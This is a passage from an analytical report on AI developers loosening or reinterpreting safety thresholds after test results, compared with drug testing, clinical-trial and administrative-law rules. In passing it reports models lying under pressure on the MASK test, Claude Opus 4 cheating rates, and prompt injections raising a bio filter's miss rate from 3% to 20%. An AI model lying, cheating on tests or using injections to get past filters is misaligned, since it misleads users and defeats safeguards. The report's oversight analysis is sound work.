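| 14 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 0.67% on "MASK-Rectified" |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 1.90% on "MASK-Rectified" |

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 49%, which Gallagher mistakenly calls an honesty rate. The model passed by one point, but with 1,000 questions the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so a new set of similar questions could easily have put it over the limit.

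In December, xAI (2025) repeated the limit word for word in a revised framework. It didn't add an exception for coding models, although it had known about the coding model's score for four months. This makes it harder to argue that xAI never meant the limit to cover them.

The April score in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is hard to interpret because xAI didn't explain how it had modified MASK. It compared the new model's 27% with 43% for Grok 4, the same figure it had published in November. Either the modification didn't change Grok 4's score, or xAI compared scores from two versions of the test. xAI also left Grok 4.1's 49% out of the comparison. It gave no score for Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode, explaining that MASK's instructions interfered with those of the individual agents. xAI still offered that mode to users, with no result to compare with the limit.

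Then in June, xAI (2026) removed the limit. Under the new framework, the company will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The framework refers to risk tiers and safety margins but gives no numbers for them, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

This order of events doesn't suggest that xAI removed the limit to rescue a model that had failed. The coding model had gone on sale ten months earlier, and all the scores published since then had been below 50%. But the removal came two weeks before xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), which switched to MASK-Rectified. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* explains that the new grading no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role.

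The new grading is a reasonable correction, since a model that plays a zoo employee and promises mammoths may be acting out the scene it was given. But xAI published no scores for Grok 4.5 or 4.6 under the old grading, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 27% to below 1% came from the change in grading rather than the model, or whether Grok 4.5 would have met the old limit.

AI Lab Watch thought the limit was nearly worthless from the start. MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions pressure it to, which reveals little about whether it secretly pursues goals of its own. A 50% limit is also looser than it sounds, because evasions and refusals don't count as lies. Grok 2, for example, lied 63% of the time and was honest only 14% of the time. If this criticism is right, xAI lost little protection by dropping the limit. But outsiders could see that a model had exceeded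 the limit, and they can't check an overall judgement in the same way.

### Limits with undefined terms

If a limit is loosely worded, a developer can reinterpret it instead of rewriting it. xAI's August 2025 framework also required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. AI Lab Watch pointed out that xAI hadn't specified whether the limit covered questions disguised to get past the safeguards.

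The input filter for Grok 4.1 missed 3% of direct questions about restricted biology, but 20% when the questions came with a prompt injection (text that tries to override the system's instructions). The model may refuse a question that the filter misses, so the rate at which the system answers could be lower. Still, a system could meet the 5% limit on direct questions and exceed it when prompt injections are added, and xAI could decide which figure counts after seeing both.

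xAI had also dropped an earlier set of thresholds. In February 2025 it published a draft framework with example thresholds for cybersecurity tests. It released Grok 4 in July, and according to AI Lab Watch the model scored well above them. The August framework no longer included them. xAI stated there that outside tests on realistic tasks had found its models less able than a human professional at cyberattacks. That may be better evidence than the original tests, and xAI had never put the draft into force. But the thresholds disappeared after a model had exceeded them, and xAI didn't explain the connection, if there was one.

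### OpenAI's reading of its rule for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity, on 5 February 2026. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (the pursuit of aims the developer didn't intend) under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. She reports that OpenAI said at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

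OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a model with harmful aims has fewer chances to act on them if it can't work for long without a person. But OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. Its reading therefore makes the safeguards depend on a finding it can't reliably make, so a lack of evidence has the same effect as evidence that the model is safe. When Anthropic faced similar uncertainty about Claude Opus 4, it applied the stronger safeguards.

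The text of the rule stayed the same, but OpenAI made its interpretation public only with the model that benefited from it. This makes the interpretation closer to a retroactive change than a prospective one, even if OpenAI's staff had always understood the rule this way. OpenAI had predicted in the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that a model would soon reach High, and it could have clarified the wording then, before the interpretation affected a particular release.

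### Google's reliance on earlier evaluations

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google committed to new evaluations whenever a model update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done more safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

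A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. This is plausible but unproven, because Google could also have finished two separate projects in the same month.

Google's first answer, even if accurate, wouldn't settle the question, because the commitment, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on how much performance improves, and an update can greatly improve performance without a new underlying model. The increase looks material, although the previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer comparison than ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. The second answer is a better defence. If Google ran the additional evaluations before the launch, it kept its commitment to test, and the remaining complaint is that it didn't publish the results.

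Google had no published unfavourable result to avoid. Deciding that an update is out of scope can prevent such a result from being produced. That decision is harder to challenge than a moved threshold, because outsiders can at least apply the old threshold to a published score.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. The company rated several models, including o1, as medium risk for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked their release. On 15 April 2025, it published a new version of the framework that no longer tracked persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead deal with this risk through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse of its products.

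No published score had reached the level that would have blocked a release, so OpenAI appears to have made the change before it would have affected any release. OpenAI also had some reason to doubt that persuasion tests could support a release rule. One of its tests, MakeMeSay, gives a model 15 turns to trick another model into saying a secret codeword. xAI, which used the same test on Grok 4.20 in April 2026, described it as a particularly simple benchmark of manipulation.

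But poor tests are a reason to build better ones, and without the category, a bad result on a better test no longer has the consequence it would have had. Usage rules can limit harm after a release, but they don't require the company to hold back a model that is too persuasive.

Another OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does include manipulation. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. xAI uses the same four areas in its June 2026 framework and attributes them to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company can therefore drop a risk from the framework it wrote for itself and keep it in one that follows an outside standard. Readers need to find out which document governs releases to know whether a category still matters.

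### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The old policy required the company to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also cited the pressure on staff to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Gallagher considers Anthropic's case the most important of those she describes, because it reveals a kind of failure that current laws can't address.

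Kaplan's reason is that if Anthropic pauses and its rivals continue, the world may face the same dangerous models from less careful companies. This argument doesn't depend on any particular test result, so it would have been as strong in 2023 as in 2026, and the company could have foreseen it. It also has no obvious limit, because it can justify dropping any safeguard that slows a company down as long as one serious competitor continues.

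A different defence of the change follows from Karnofsky's point about pressure. If a severe consequence tempts staff to understate what a model can do, a milder one might produce more honest assessments. Anthropic would then give up some of the rule's force in return for better information.

The early evidence for this is mixed. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published its staff survey without selective follow-up, but it still concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for automated AI research, which it had revised. A model whose result leaves less room for judgement will be a clearer test of the policy.

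Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 under the old policy earlier that month, so it didn't need version 3.0 to release a model that had already failed. Karnofsky had also been working towards the change for about a year. But Anthropic had just described its AI research finding for Opus 4.6 as more tenuous than for any previous model. When it gave up the commitment to pause, it therefore had good reason to expect that later models would come closer to the thresholds.

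Anthropic had also rewritten its threshold for the most serious chemical and biological weapons by the time it released Claude Opus 4.8. The older wording covered a model that could help threat actors create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The newer wording covers a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise otherwise available only from a small number of world-leading specialists. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic called this change a clarification.

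The new wording appears to demand more. A model that saved a skilled team months of work might give it real help without matching a leading specialist, so the model could meet the older description but not the newer one. Anthropic may have always had the higher standard in mind. If so, every past finding should stay the same under both wordings, and the company could show this by giving its conclusion under each.

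The distinction matters for Opus 4.8 because Anthropic didn't run the full set of tests on it and relied instead on an earlier assessment of Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview fell short of the older, broader threshold, it also fell short of the newer one. But if Anthropic established only that Mythos Preview fell short of the newer threshold, neither model has a clear result under the older one.

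### Whether a rule that can change still binds

Developers say that they will revise their frameworks. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft says it expects to revise the framework significantly as AI capabilities and risk management practices advance. This is sensible because a fixed rule can do harm. A developer that kept the original MASK limit forever might train its models to avoid role-play without learning whether they deceive people in earnest. A threshold tied to a saturated test might trigger expensive safeguards for every new model, whether or not it was dangerous.

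The opposing argument is that a company's promise means little if it can be withdrawn whenever it becomes burdensome. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, quoted by Gallagher, predicted that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that developers depend on investors and suppliers of computing power who won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns. Version 3.0 fits this prediction, but it also fits Karnofsky's view that the old commitment was badly designed.

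In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. They found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification. They argued that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily distinguish a legitimate adaptation from a retreat.

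Their scores depend on judgement and measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This helps to explain why weakening is hard to see, since a company with no measurable limit can accept more risk from one model to the next without changing its framework.

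A log is useful only if its dates are accurate. AI Lab Watch noticed that xAI had removed the UK AI Security Institute's name from the Grok 4 model card on 21 or 22 August 2025 but left the card's last-updated date at 20 August. xAI continued to cite third-party testing for its claim about Grok 4's cyber abilities. A week after the criticism first appeared, xAI had not replied to AI Lab Watch. An unannounced edit to a framework could similarly hide whether a rule came before or after a result.

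The need to revise rules is a good reason to change the requirements for future models, but a much weaker reason to change them for a model that has already been tested, because the developer can finish that assessment under the old rule and revise the rule afterwards. Waiting does little harm if the old rule is merely imperfect. California now requires large developers to publish their reasons when they materially change a framework, but readers can't tell from the published reasons alone whether the developer would have made the same change after a favourable result.

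When an existing rule is wrong for a particular model, the developer can make an open exception. It can state that the model exceeded the limit, explain why it is releasing the model anyway, and leave the limit in place for the next model. xAI could have done this with Grok Code Fast 1, and a clause in its framework might have allowed it. Readers could then have judged the reasons for the exception, and xAI would have had to give new reasons the next time a model exceeded the limit.

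Tightening a rule after a test raises less suspicion than loosening one, because the developer doesn't benefit directly. A developer that discovers a new danger shouldn't have to wait for its next model to add safeguards. It should still report the result under both the old and new rules. Otherwise, a later return to the old threshold could look like a new concession or go unnoticed.

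## How drug testing, clinical trials and administrative law treat unwelcome results

AI developers mostly write their own rules for revising a test result or a threshold, while drug makers, medical researchers and US government agencies must follow rules that others set. Those rules address many of the same temptations.

### When a batch of medicine fails a test

A drug maker tests whether each batch meets the product's specification before selling it. The specification might require between 90% and 110% of the labelled amount of the active ingredient. US regulations require the maker to investigate any result outside the limits, even if it has already rejected the batch, because the same fault may affect other batches. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a procedure for investigating such results from chemical tests in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results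 for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022).

The investigation starts in the laboratory, if possible before staff discard the material they tested. A supervisor discusses the method with the analyst, examines the raw data, and checks the calculations, instruments and reference materials. The supervisor shouldn't assume a cause, and the laboratory should test any cause it suspects. For example, if it suspects a brief malfunction, it can run the same solution through the instrument again. An analyst who makes an obvious mistake, such as spilling a sample, should record it immediately and stop rather than finish the test to see the result.

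The laboratory can invalidate the result only if it finds an assignable cause, meaning a documented event that can reasonably explain the result. The retest result then replaces the original, but the maker has to keep the original data and a record of the error.

If the laboratory finds no such cause, the company's quality unit, which approves or rejects batches, reviews the production process. It may also order retests of the original sample, often by a second analyst. The company should set the maximum number of retests in advance and not change it in response to the results.

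| What the investigation finds | Original result | Batch |
|---|---|---|
| A documented laboratory error | Stays on file but drops out of the decision | The retest results replace the original |
| A fault in the product | Stands | The maker rejects it |
| Neither | Counts alongside every retest | The quality unit decides, erring on the side of caution |

In the FDA's example of an inconclusive investigation, a batch first tests at 89.5%, just below the limit, and seven retests then fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. If a full investigation finds no problem in the laboratory, the production records or the product's history, the quality unit might reasonably release the batch. Other evidence can therefore outweigh an unexplained failing result, but the maker can't delete that result.

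The maker also cannot make a failing batch pass by averaging its test results. Results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, which meets the specification, but the two retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% have the same average and suggest that the test may be unreliable. The FDA wants the quality unit to judge the individual results. It also says that a laboratory should never discard a chemical test result just because it is a statistical outlier. Biological tests vary more, so a laboratory may sometimes exclude an outlier from their results if it chose the statistical method in advance.

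### The Barr ruling

FDA inspectors found that some companies kept testing until they got a pass and then ignored the failures, a practice the agency calls "testing into compliance". The US District Court for the District of New Jersey issued the leading ruling on this practice, *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, in February 1993.

Barr had previously discarded failing results whenever the retests passed. By the time of the hearing, it had a more careful procedure for cases where a laboratory investigation was inconclusive. Two other analysts retested the sample, and Barr released the batch if both retests and the average of all three results passed. Judge Alfred Wolin rejected this procedure too. Government witnesses had pointed out that it would pass a batch with results of 89, 91 and 91, even though such small differences might reflect only the imprecision of the instrument.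 Wolin also didn't accept Barr's defence that other companies did the same.

Wolin also rejected as extreme the government's position that a maker must reject a batch after a single failing result unless it can invalidate that result. He accepted that a laboratory can't always identify an analyst's mistake, and that enough passing retests can outweigh an unexplained failure. He suggested that seven passes out of eight might be enough but five out of six would not, and that the product's history also mattered.

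Wolin stopped the distribution of 24 products until Barr had validated its manufacturing processes, and ordered the recall of 12 of the 15 batches he considered. One of the recalled batches contained aspirin and codeine. Among the first ten tablets tested, one had only 64.8% of the expected codeine. Barr tested 50 more, which all passed, and released the batch. Wolin ordered its recall because the product had a history of uneven tablets and Barr had no reason to think the first ten were unrepresentative. He did not order the recall of a batch of another drug after Barr showed that its analysts hadn't followed the test protocol. Under a later consent order, the FDA could bill Barr for monitoring its compliance, at suggested rates of $49 to $59 an hour, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet.

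### What the drug rules would mean for an AI developer

Under similar rules, an AI developer would have to investigate a bad result before rerunning the test, set the number of reruns in advance and keep every result. Some of Anthropic's corrections would meet these rules. The bug that shrank some models' context windows, for example, was a specific event that could explain low scores. Anthropic also identified a possible cause when it said that a grader had wrongly penalised Mythos Preview in a DNA design test. But a drug laboratory would have to test that explanation. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be to regrade the answers and report the new score.

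AI tests are rarely as trustworthy as drug tests. Drug makers must use scientifically sound specifications and validate the accuracy and reproducibility of their methods. Laboratory errors should therefore be rare, and the FDA treats frequent ones as a sign of poor training, equipment or work. By contrast, OpenAI found many faulty tasks in both of the coding benchmarks it audited. An AI threshold may also be only a provisional guess about where the danger begins. A developer that applied the drug rules strictly could have to accept an unwelcome result from an unsound test.

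The FDA's procedure also begins only when a product fails, although the agency advises caution about results that barely pass. This one-sided checking does little harm when errors are rare, but a developer using an error-prone AI test would need to check passing results as carefully as failing ones.

A language model's outputs also vary from run to run, so AI tests are more like microbiological tests than chemical ones. The US Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines, prefers averages for microbiological tests because living organisms vary so much. This supports pooling the runs of an AI test to estimate a failure rate, even though the FDA advises against averaging a failed chemical test with its retests.

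Pooling results can hide a rare, serious failure. When a drug maker tests whether its tablets are all alike, it can't dismiss an odd tablet as an outlier, because the test is meant to find odd tablets. Similarly, a developer shouldn't dismiss a transcript in which a model helps someone build a weapon, even if the model's other fifty answers were harmless.

### Switched outcomes in clinical trials

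Before a clinical trial, researchers choose the outcomes they will judge a treatment by, such as deaths within a year. They usually name one or two primary outcomes and a longer list of secondary ones. If they can choose among many outcomes after seeing the data, they may find one that looks good by chance, much as repeating a test eventually produces a pass. Laws in the United States and elsewhere therefore require researchers to register their planned outcomes publicly.

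Researchers can still change their plans. Under CONSORT, a widely used standard for reporting trials, they have to define the outcomes they planned and disclose any changes made after the trial began, with reasons. ICH E9, an international guideline, recommends that researchers finalise a detailed analysis plan before they find out which patients received which treatment. Until then, they can look at the data and decide, for example, which patients to exclude, without knowing which choice would favour the treatment.

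In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) assessed how well five leading medical journals enforced the CONSORT standard by examining every trial the journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They compared the outcomes in each article with those in a protocol that predated the trial or, if none was available, in the public register. A second researcher checked each comparison, and a senior colleague then repeated it. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article disclosed the change.

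| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planned primary outcomes reported correctly | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Planned secondary outcomes reported correctly | 450 of 818 (55%) |
| New outcomes added without disclosure | 365, or 5.4 per trial |
| Share of new outcomes disclosed as new | 13.7% |
| Trials that needed a correction letter | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Correction letters published | 23 of 58 (40%) |

The researchers sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, but after an average of 150 days. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a task that had taken the researchers one to seven hours per trial. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* also said they lacked the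 space to report all the planned outcomes, although articles in the sample included an average of five new outcomes that were not disclosed as new.

Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected more persuasively that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor or wrong. But CONSORT allows researchers to replace a poor outcome if they disclose the change. Goldacre and colleagues were similarly open when they added two measures to their study and identified them as additions.

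The team counted undisclosed changes without judging their motives or effects, so the study doesn't show how often researchers switched outcomes to make a treatment look better. It cites an earlier review that found eight studies of this question, in which switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in half the trials.

An AI developer that followed CONSORT would list its planned tests before running them, report the result of each one, and identify any test it later changed or added. Anthropic partly did this for Claude Opus 4.8 when it added a new measure of RNA prediction but still published the original one. A developer could go further by following ICH E9 and having staff decide which transcripts to exclude without knowing how each decision would affect the model's position relative to the threshold.

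This would be harder for a developer than for medical researchers. A trial usually tests the same treatment throughout, and an outcome such as death doesn't become obsolete. A developer may test several snapshots of a model that is still changing, and a planned test may saturate before the release. Evaluators also need to follow up surprises, such as the cybersecurity abilities that Anthropic's staff noticed in Opus 4.6. These are good reasons to change a plan, but the developer can still disclose the change.

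COMPare also shows how weak a disclosure rule can be when nobody enforces it. CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsers, though the *New England Journal of Medicine* denied ever requiring authors to comply. The researchers could at least find the original plans in public registers, whereas for most AI evaluations an outsider has no earlier plan to compare with the system card.

### When a government agency changes its position

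US courts can set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court explained how this test applies to an agency that abandons a safety rule.

In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic seatbelts. Its road safety agency expected about 60% of new cars to have airbags. But by 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and people could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off. The agency decided that the rule might achieve little for its cost of about $1 billion, and rescinded it.

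All nine justices agreed that the agency had acted arbitrarily, at least by not discussing an airbag requirement. The agency still considered airbags effective and could have required them if detachable belts wouldn't work. Lawyers defending the decision gave the Court reasons for rejecting an airbag requirement, but White refused to rely on them because a court can uphold an agency's decision only for reasons the agency itself gave.

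The Court also found, by five votes to four, that the agency had dismissed the benefits of detachable belts too quickly. An agency may rescind a rule because it is uncertain that the rule will work, but it can't just cite "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain the available evidence, connect that evidence to its decision and, in general, justify rescinding the rule before looking for more.

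The test is still fairly lenient. White told the agency to reconsider its decision but didn't order it to require airbags. Bolinder (2026) stresses that courts should uphold even an unwise decision if the agency has explained it and connected it rationally to the purpose of the law. Pierce (2026) quotes Justice William Rehnquist's partial dissent, which treated a change of administration as a reasonable basis for an agency to reconsider the costs and benefits of its programmes.

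In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court clarified how strong an agency's reasons for changing a policy must be. The Federal Communications Commission had begun to treat even a single broadcast swear word as potentially indecent, reversing its more lenient policy. The Court upheld the change by five votes to four, holding that the commission had to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but didn't have to prove that they were better than its reasons for the old one. An agency must give a more detailed explanation if its new policy relies on facts that contradict its earlier findings or if people depend heavily on the old policy.

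Several AI developers would have had to explain more under these standards. xAI would have had to explain why it removed the numerical limit for its dishonesty test when it could have kept one under the corrected grading, much as the road safety agency could have required airbags. OpenAI would have needed more than its uncertainty about GPT-5.3-Codex's long-range autonomy to justify omitting safeguards against misalignment.

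Under the *Fox* standard, if Anthropic's new wording for its most serious chemical and biological threshold covers fewer models than the old wording did, Anthropic would have to acknowledge a change and couldn't just call it a clarification. Google's spokesperson added a second defence of the Deep Think release, and a reviewer would want evidence that Google had relied on it before the launch.

The comparison with agencies is weaker for enforcement. Congress had made safety the overriding purpose of the car safety law, so the justices could judge the agency's reasons against a goal the agency hadn't chosen. An AI developer writes its own safety framework and can change both the goals and the rules in it. Courts also defer to an agency's expertise partly because Congress gave it the job. A developer may have equal expertise, but it also profits from the product it is judging, and it has no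 equivalent of a newly elected government to justify a change of priorities.

Even a court with power over developers could check only whether a developer's stated reasons were rational and supported by the evidence. Like other readers, it would struggle to tell whether the developer had changed a threshold to fit a result.

### When leaving out data is misconduct

US federal policy defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Falsification covers manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the research record no longer represents the research accurately. A researcher can therefore falsify the record by omitting results, even if every published number is correct.

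Investigators also have to show that the researcher departed significantly from the field's accepted practices and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. They need to prove this only by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. Honest errors and differences of opinion don't count as misconduct.

If an AI developer's employee ran a test five times and knowingly reported the best run as if it were the only one, this would fit the definition of falsification. Publishing all five runs and arguing badly that four were unreliable would not, because readers would have an accurate record. By that reasoning, METR protected itself when it published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, regardless of which one a reader prefers. An employee who deliberately gave a model poor tools to keep its score on a dangerous-capability test low, and hid this from readers, could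 also be guilty of falsification.

Anthropic first published wrong cheating rates for Claude Opus 4 and later corrected them. This would count as an honest error unless someone knew the rates were wrong or recklessly ignored the possibility. Nothing in the published correction suggests either, and the size of the error doesn't establish intent.

The federal rules mainly apply to research that the government funds or conducts, so they generally don't cover a company's privately funded tests of its own models. They also poorly fit how developers make decisions. A misconduct inquiry usually examines what particular researchers did, but a misleading system card can result from small choices by many people, none of whom meant to mislead.

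The requirement to show a departure from accepted practice would also be harder to meet, because AI evaluators have few written standards that the whole field knows. A laboratory chemist who discards an unexplained failure violates such a standard, but an AI evaluator who chose the exclusions after seeing the score could plausibly reply that most people in the field do the same.

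## Standards for revising AI evaluations without arbitrariness

Since 2025, researchers have proposed several written standards for AI evaluations, all of them voluntary. Most would have developers record their plans before a test and publish more about it afterwards.

### Stating what would have changed the conclusion

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a standard for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, written in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Developers can earn partial or full credit on each criterion for how well they report a test, but the standard does not assess the quality of the test itself.

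One criterion, on falsification, gives partial credit to a developer that states what results or other evidence would have significantly changed its conclusion. For example, if it ruled out a danger because the model did badly on some easy tests, it must say which results would have shown the opposite. For full credit, it must also state whether it had preregistered how it would interpret the results, publicly or with a credible third party. Read literally, the criterion would let a developer earn full credit by admitting that it had preregistered nothing, but even that would tell readers more than they usually learn.

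The standard includes a sample answer from a fictional developer. Before testing, the developer tells the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart that any three of five listed findings would put the model in a higher risk tier. One is that the model raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. Another is that more than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs stronger safeguards. The expert panel criterion shows that a developer can preregister how it will use expert judgement, which Anthropic had not done for its staff survey on Opus 4.6.

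McCaslin and colleagues let a developer change its interpretation of the results later if it acknowledges the change. They also ask developers to report the number of runs and the results under alternative test conditions, partly to discourage them from reporting only favorable conditions.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard, which they had helped to write. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met. No report met the other seven, including the one on falsification.

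Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't say which combinations of results would change its conclusion. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publicly register a set of results that would indicate a substantially higher risk than expected, without committing to act on them. This wouldn't stop a developer from reinterpreting a bad result, but readers would see that it had done so.

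The comparison covers only three reports, all published before STREAM, so the developers weren't ignoring a standard they knew about. They were also among the more open companies at the time, and other companies published too little for a useful comparison.

OpenAI's virology testing shows why a developer should choose the version of a test before seeing any scores. OpenAI had o3 choose a single answer to each question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which requires selecting every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Nothing suggests that OpenAI picked the easier version to hide progress, because it published its result before SecureBio recommended the harder one. But a developer that had seen both sets of scores could have chosen whether to report an improvement or no change.

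### Planning the test before running it

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a step-by-step protocol for evaluating any AI system. Evaluators first settle their goals, design the test and write a project plan. They then place a time-stamped copy of the plan in a repository, collect and analyse the data, and explain any departures from the plan in a final report. The plan can be public, private or open only to a trusted third party. Evaluators who test a model repeatedly can also specify which tests they will use to track its progress during development and which they will save for the final version.

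Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with five existing studies and one hypothetical case, so they haven't shown how it works for a developer under pressure to release a model. They concede that it is poorly suited to very short timelines. It also doesn't cover how to decide from the results whether to release a model, so a developer could follow the protocol and still change its threshold afterwards. STREAM's falsification criterion would help address this omission.

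A good plan has to settle a surprising number of choices. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists those open to researchers who study how AI agents behave in economic games, moral dilemmas and similar experiments. They include:

- which models and versions to test, and which to report
- the exact wording of the prompts
- how random the model's outputs are, and how many words or tool calls it may use
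- how often to retry, and whether a refusal counts as a failure, a separate category or nothing
- how to extract an answer from the text, and which statistic to calculate from the answers
- whether to redesign the experiment after seeing the results

To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. The simulation covered 2,430 combinations of model family, instructions, question and other settings. Some combinations showed strong, human-like anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check. Safety evaluators make most of the same choices, though the experiment didn't measure a safety risk.

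Under Vaccaro's template, researchers register the model version, the exact prompts and the rules for excluding responses. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, because they could search privately for a setup that works and register only that one. They may adapt their design if they write the rule for doing so first. For instance, if a pilot test produces more than 90% correct answers, they might switch to harder questions from a backup set. A developer could use the same kind of rule to name a replacement for a dangerous-capability test before the test saturates.

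The economist John Horton and his co-authors doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because researchers can search through many versions at almost no cost. The reply is persuasive, because developers can afford to discard more runs when each one costs less.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes four reforms for tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour:

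- Developers preregister the types of harm, the harm rate they want to be able to detect, the sampling plan and the criteria for a decision.
- They claim only as much as the size and design of the test can support.
- Independent bodies keep some test questions under controlled access, so that models can't train on them.
- Independent evaluators assess whether the test is good enough for the claim.

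The second reform matters most when a model produces no harmful answers at all. If a model gives none in 520 independent trials, its true harm rate is below 0.57%, at the 95% confidence level. That would be reassuring about a common harm but not about a rare one. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 would still produce a clean result with probability:

(1 − 0.001)^520 ≈ 59%

A developer would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that figure below 5%. It should therefore base the size of a test or retest on the rate it needs to detect.

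The developer also has to decide what to count. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response from Claude 2 that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. Kaur points out that users receive responses, not prompts, so the share of harmful responses is the more relevant rate. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one measure for which the developer gave both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total.

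### How common preregistration is

Preregistration is rare in AI evaluation, as Gringras observed of safety work, though nobody has a reliable figure. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) report in *Reproducibility* that AI research venues don't require it, and that preregistration workshops at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, drew few submissions in 2020 and 2021 compared with the main event. By contrast, Vaccaro reports that the US register of clinical trials has more than half a million entries and one popular register for other research has more than 100,000 public ones.

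Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has said it uses preregistration. Anthropic set its criterion for concern in advance for a human biology trial of Opus 4.6. Other developers may also write plans that they never publish. But Carro and colleagues note that some of the largest developers don't say in recent system cards whether they ran other tests on a model and left them out.

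*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template or the randomness setting. The paper didn't try to count preregistered plans, because its system records only information that is likely to appear in published documents. Readers who can't find the settings of the final run will have even more trouble checking a promise about how many runs there would be.

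### Five conditions for a revision

These proposals and the older rules for medicines, trials and agencies suggest five conditions for setting an unfavourable result aside. The list is this report's synthesis, and no developer or regulator has adopted it as a standard.

| Condition | What the developer has to do | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A cause shown independently of the result | Prove the fault with evidence other than the unwelcome score | Assignable causes in drug testing |
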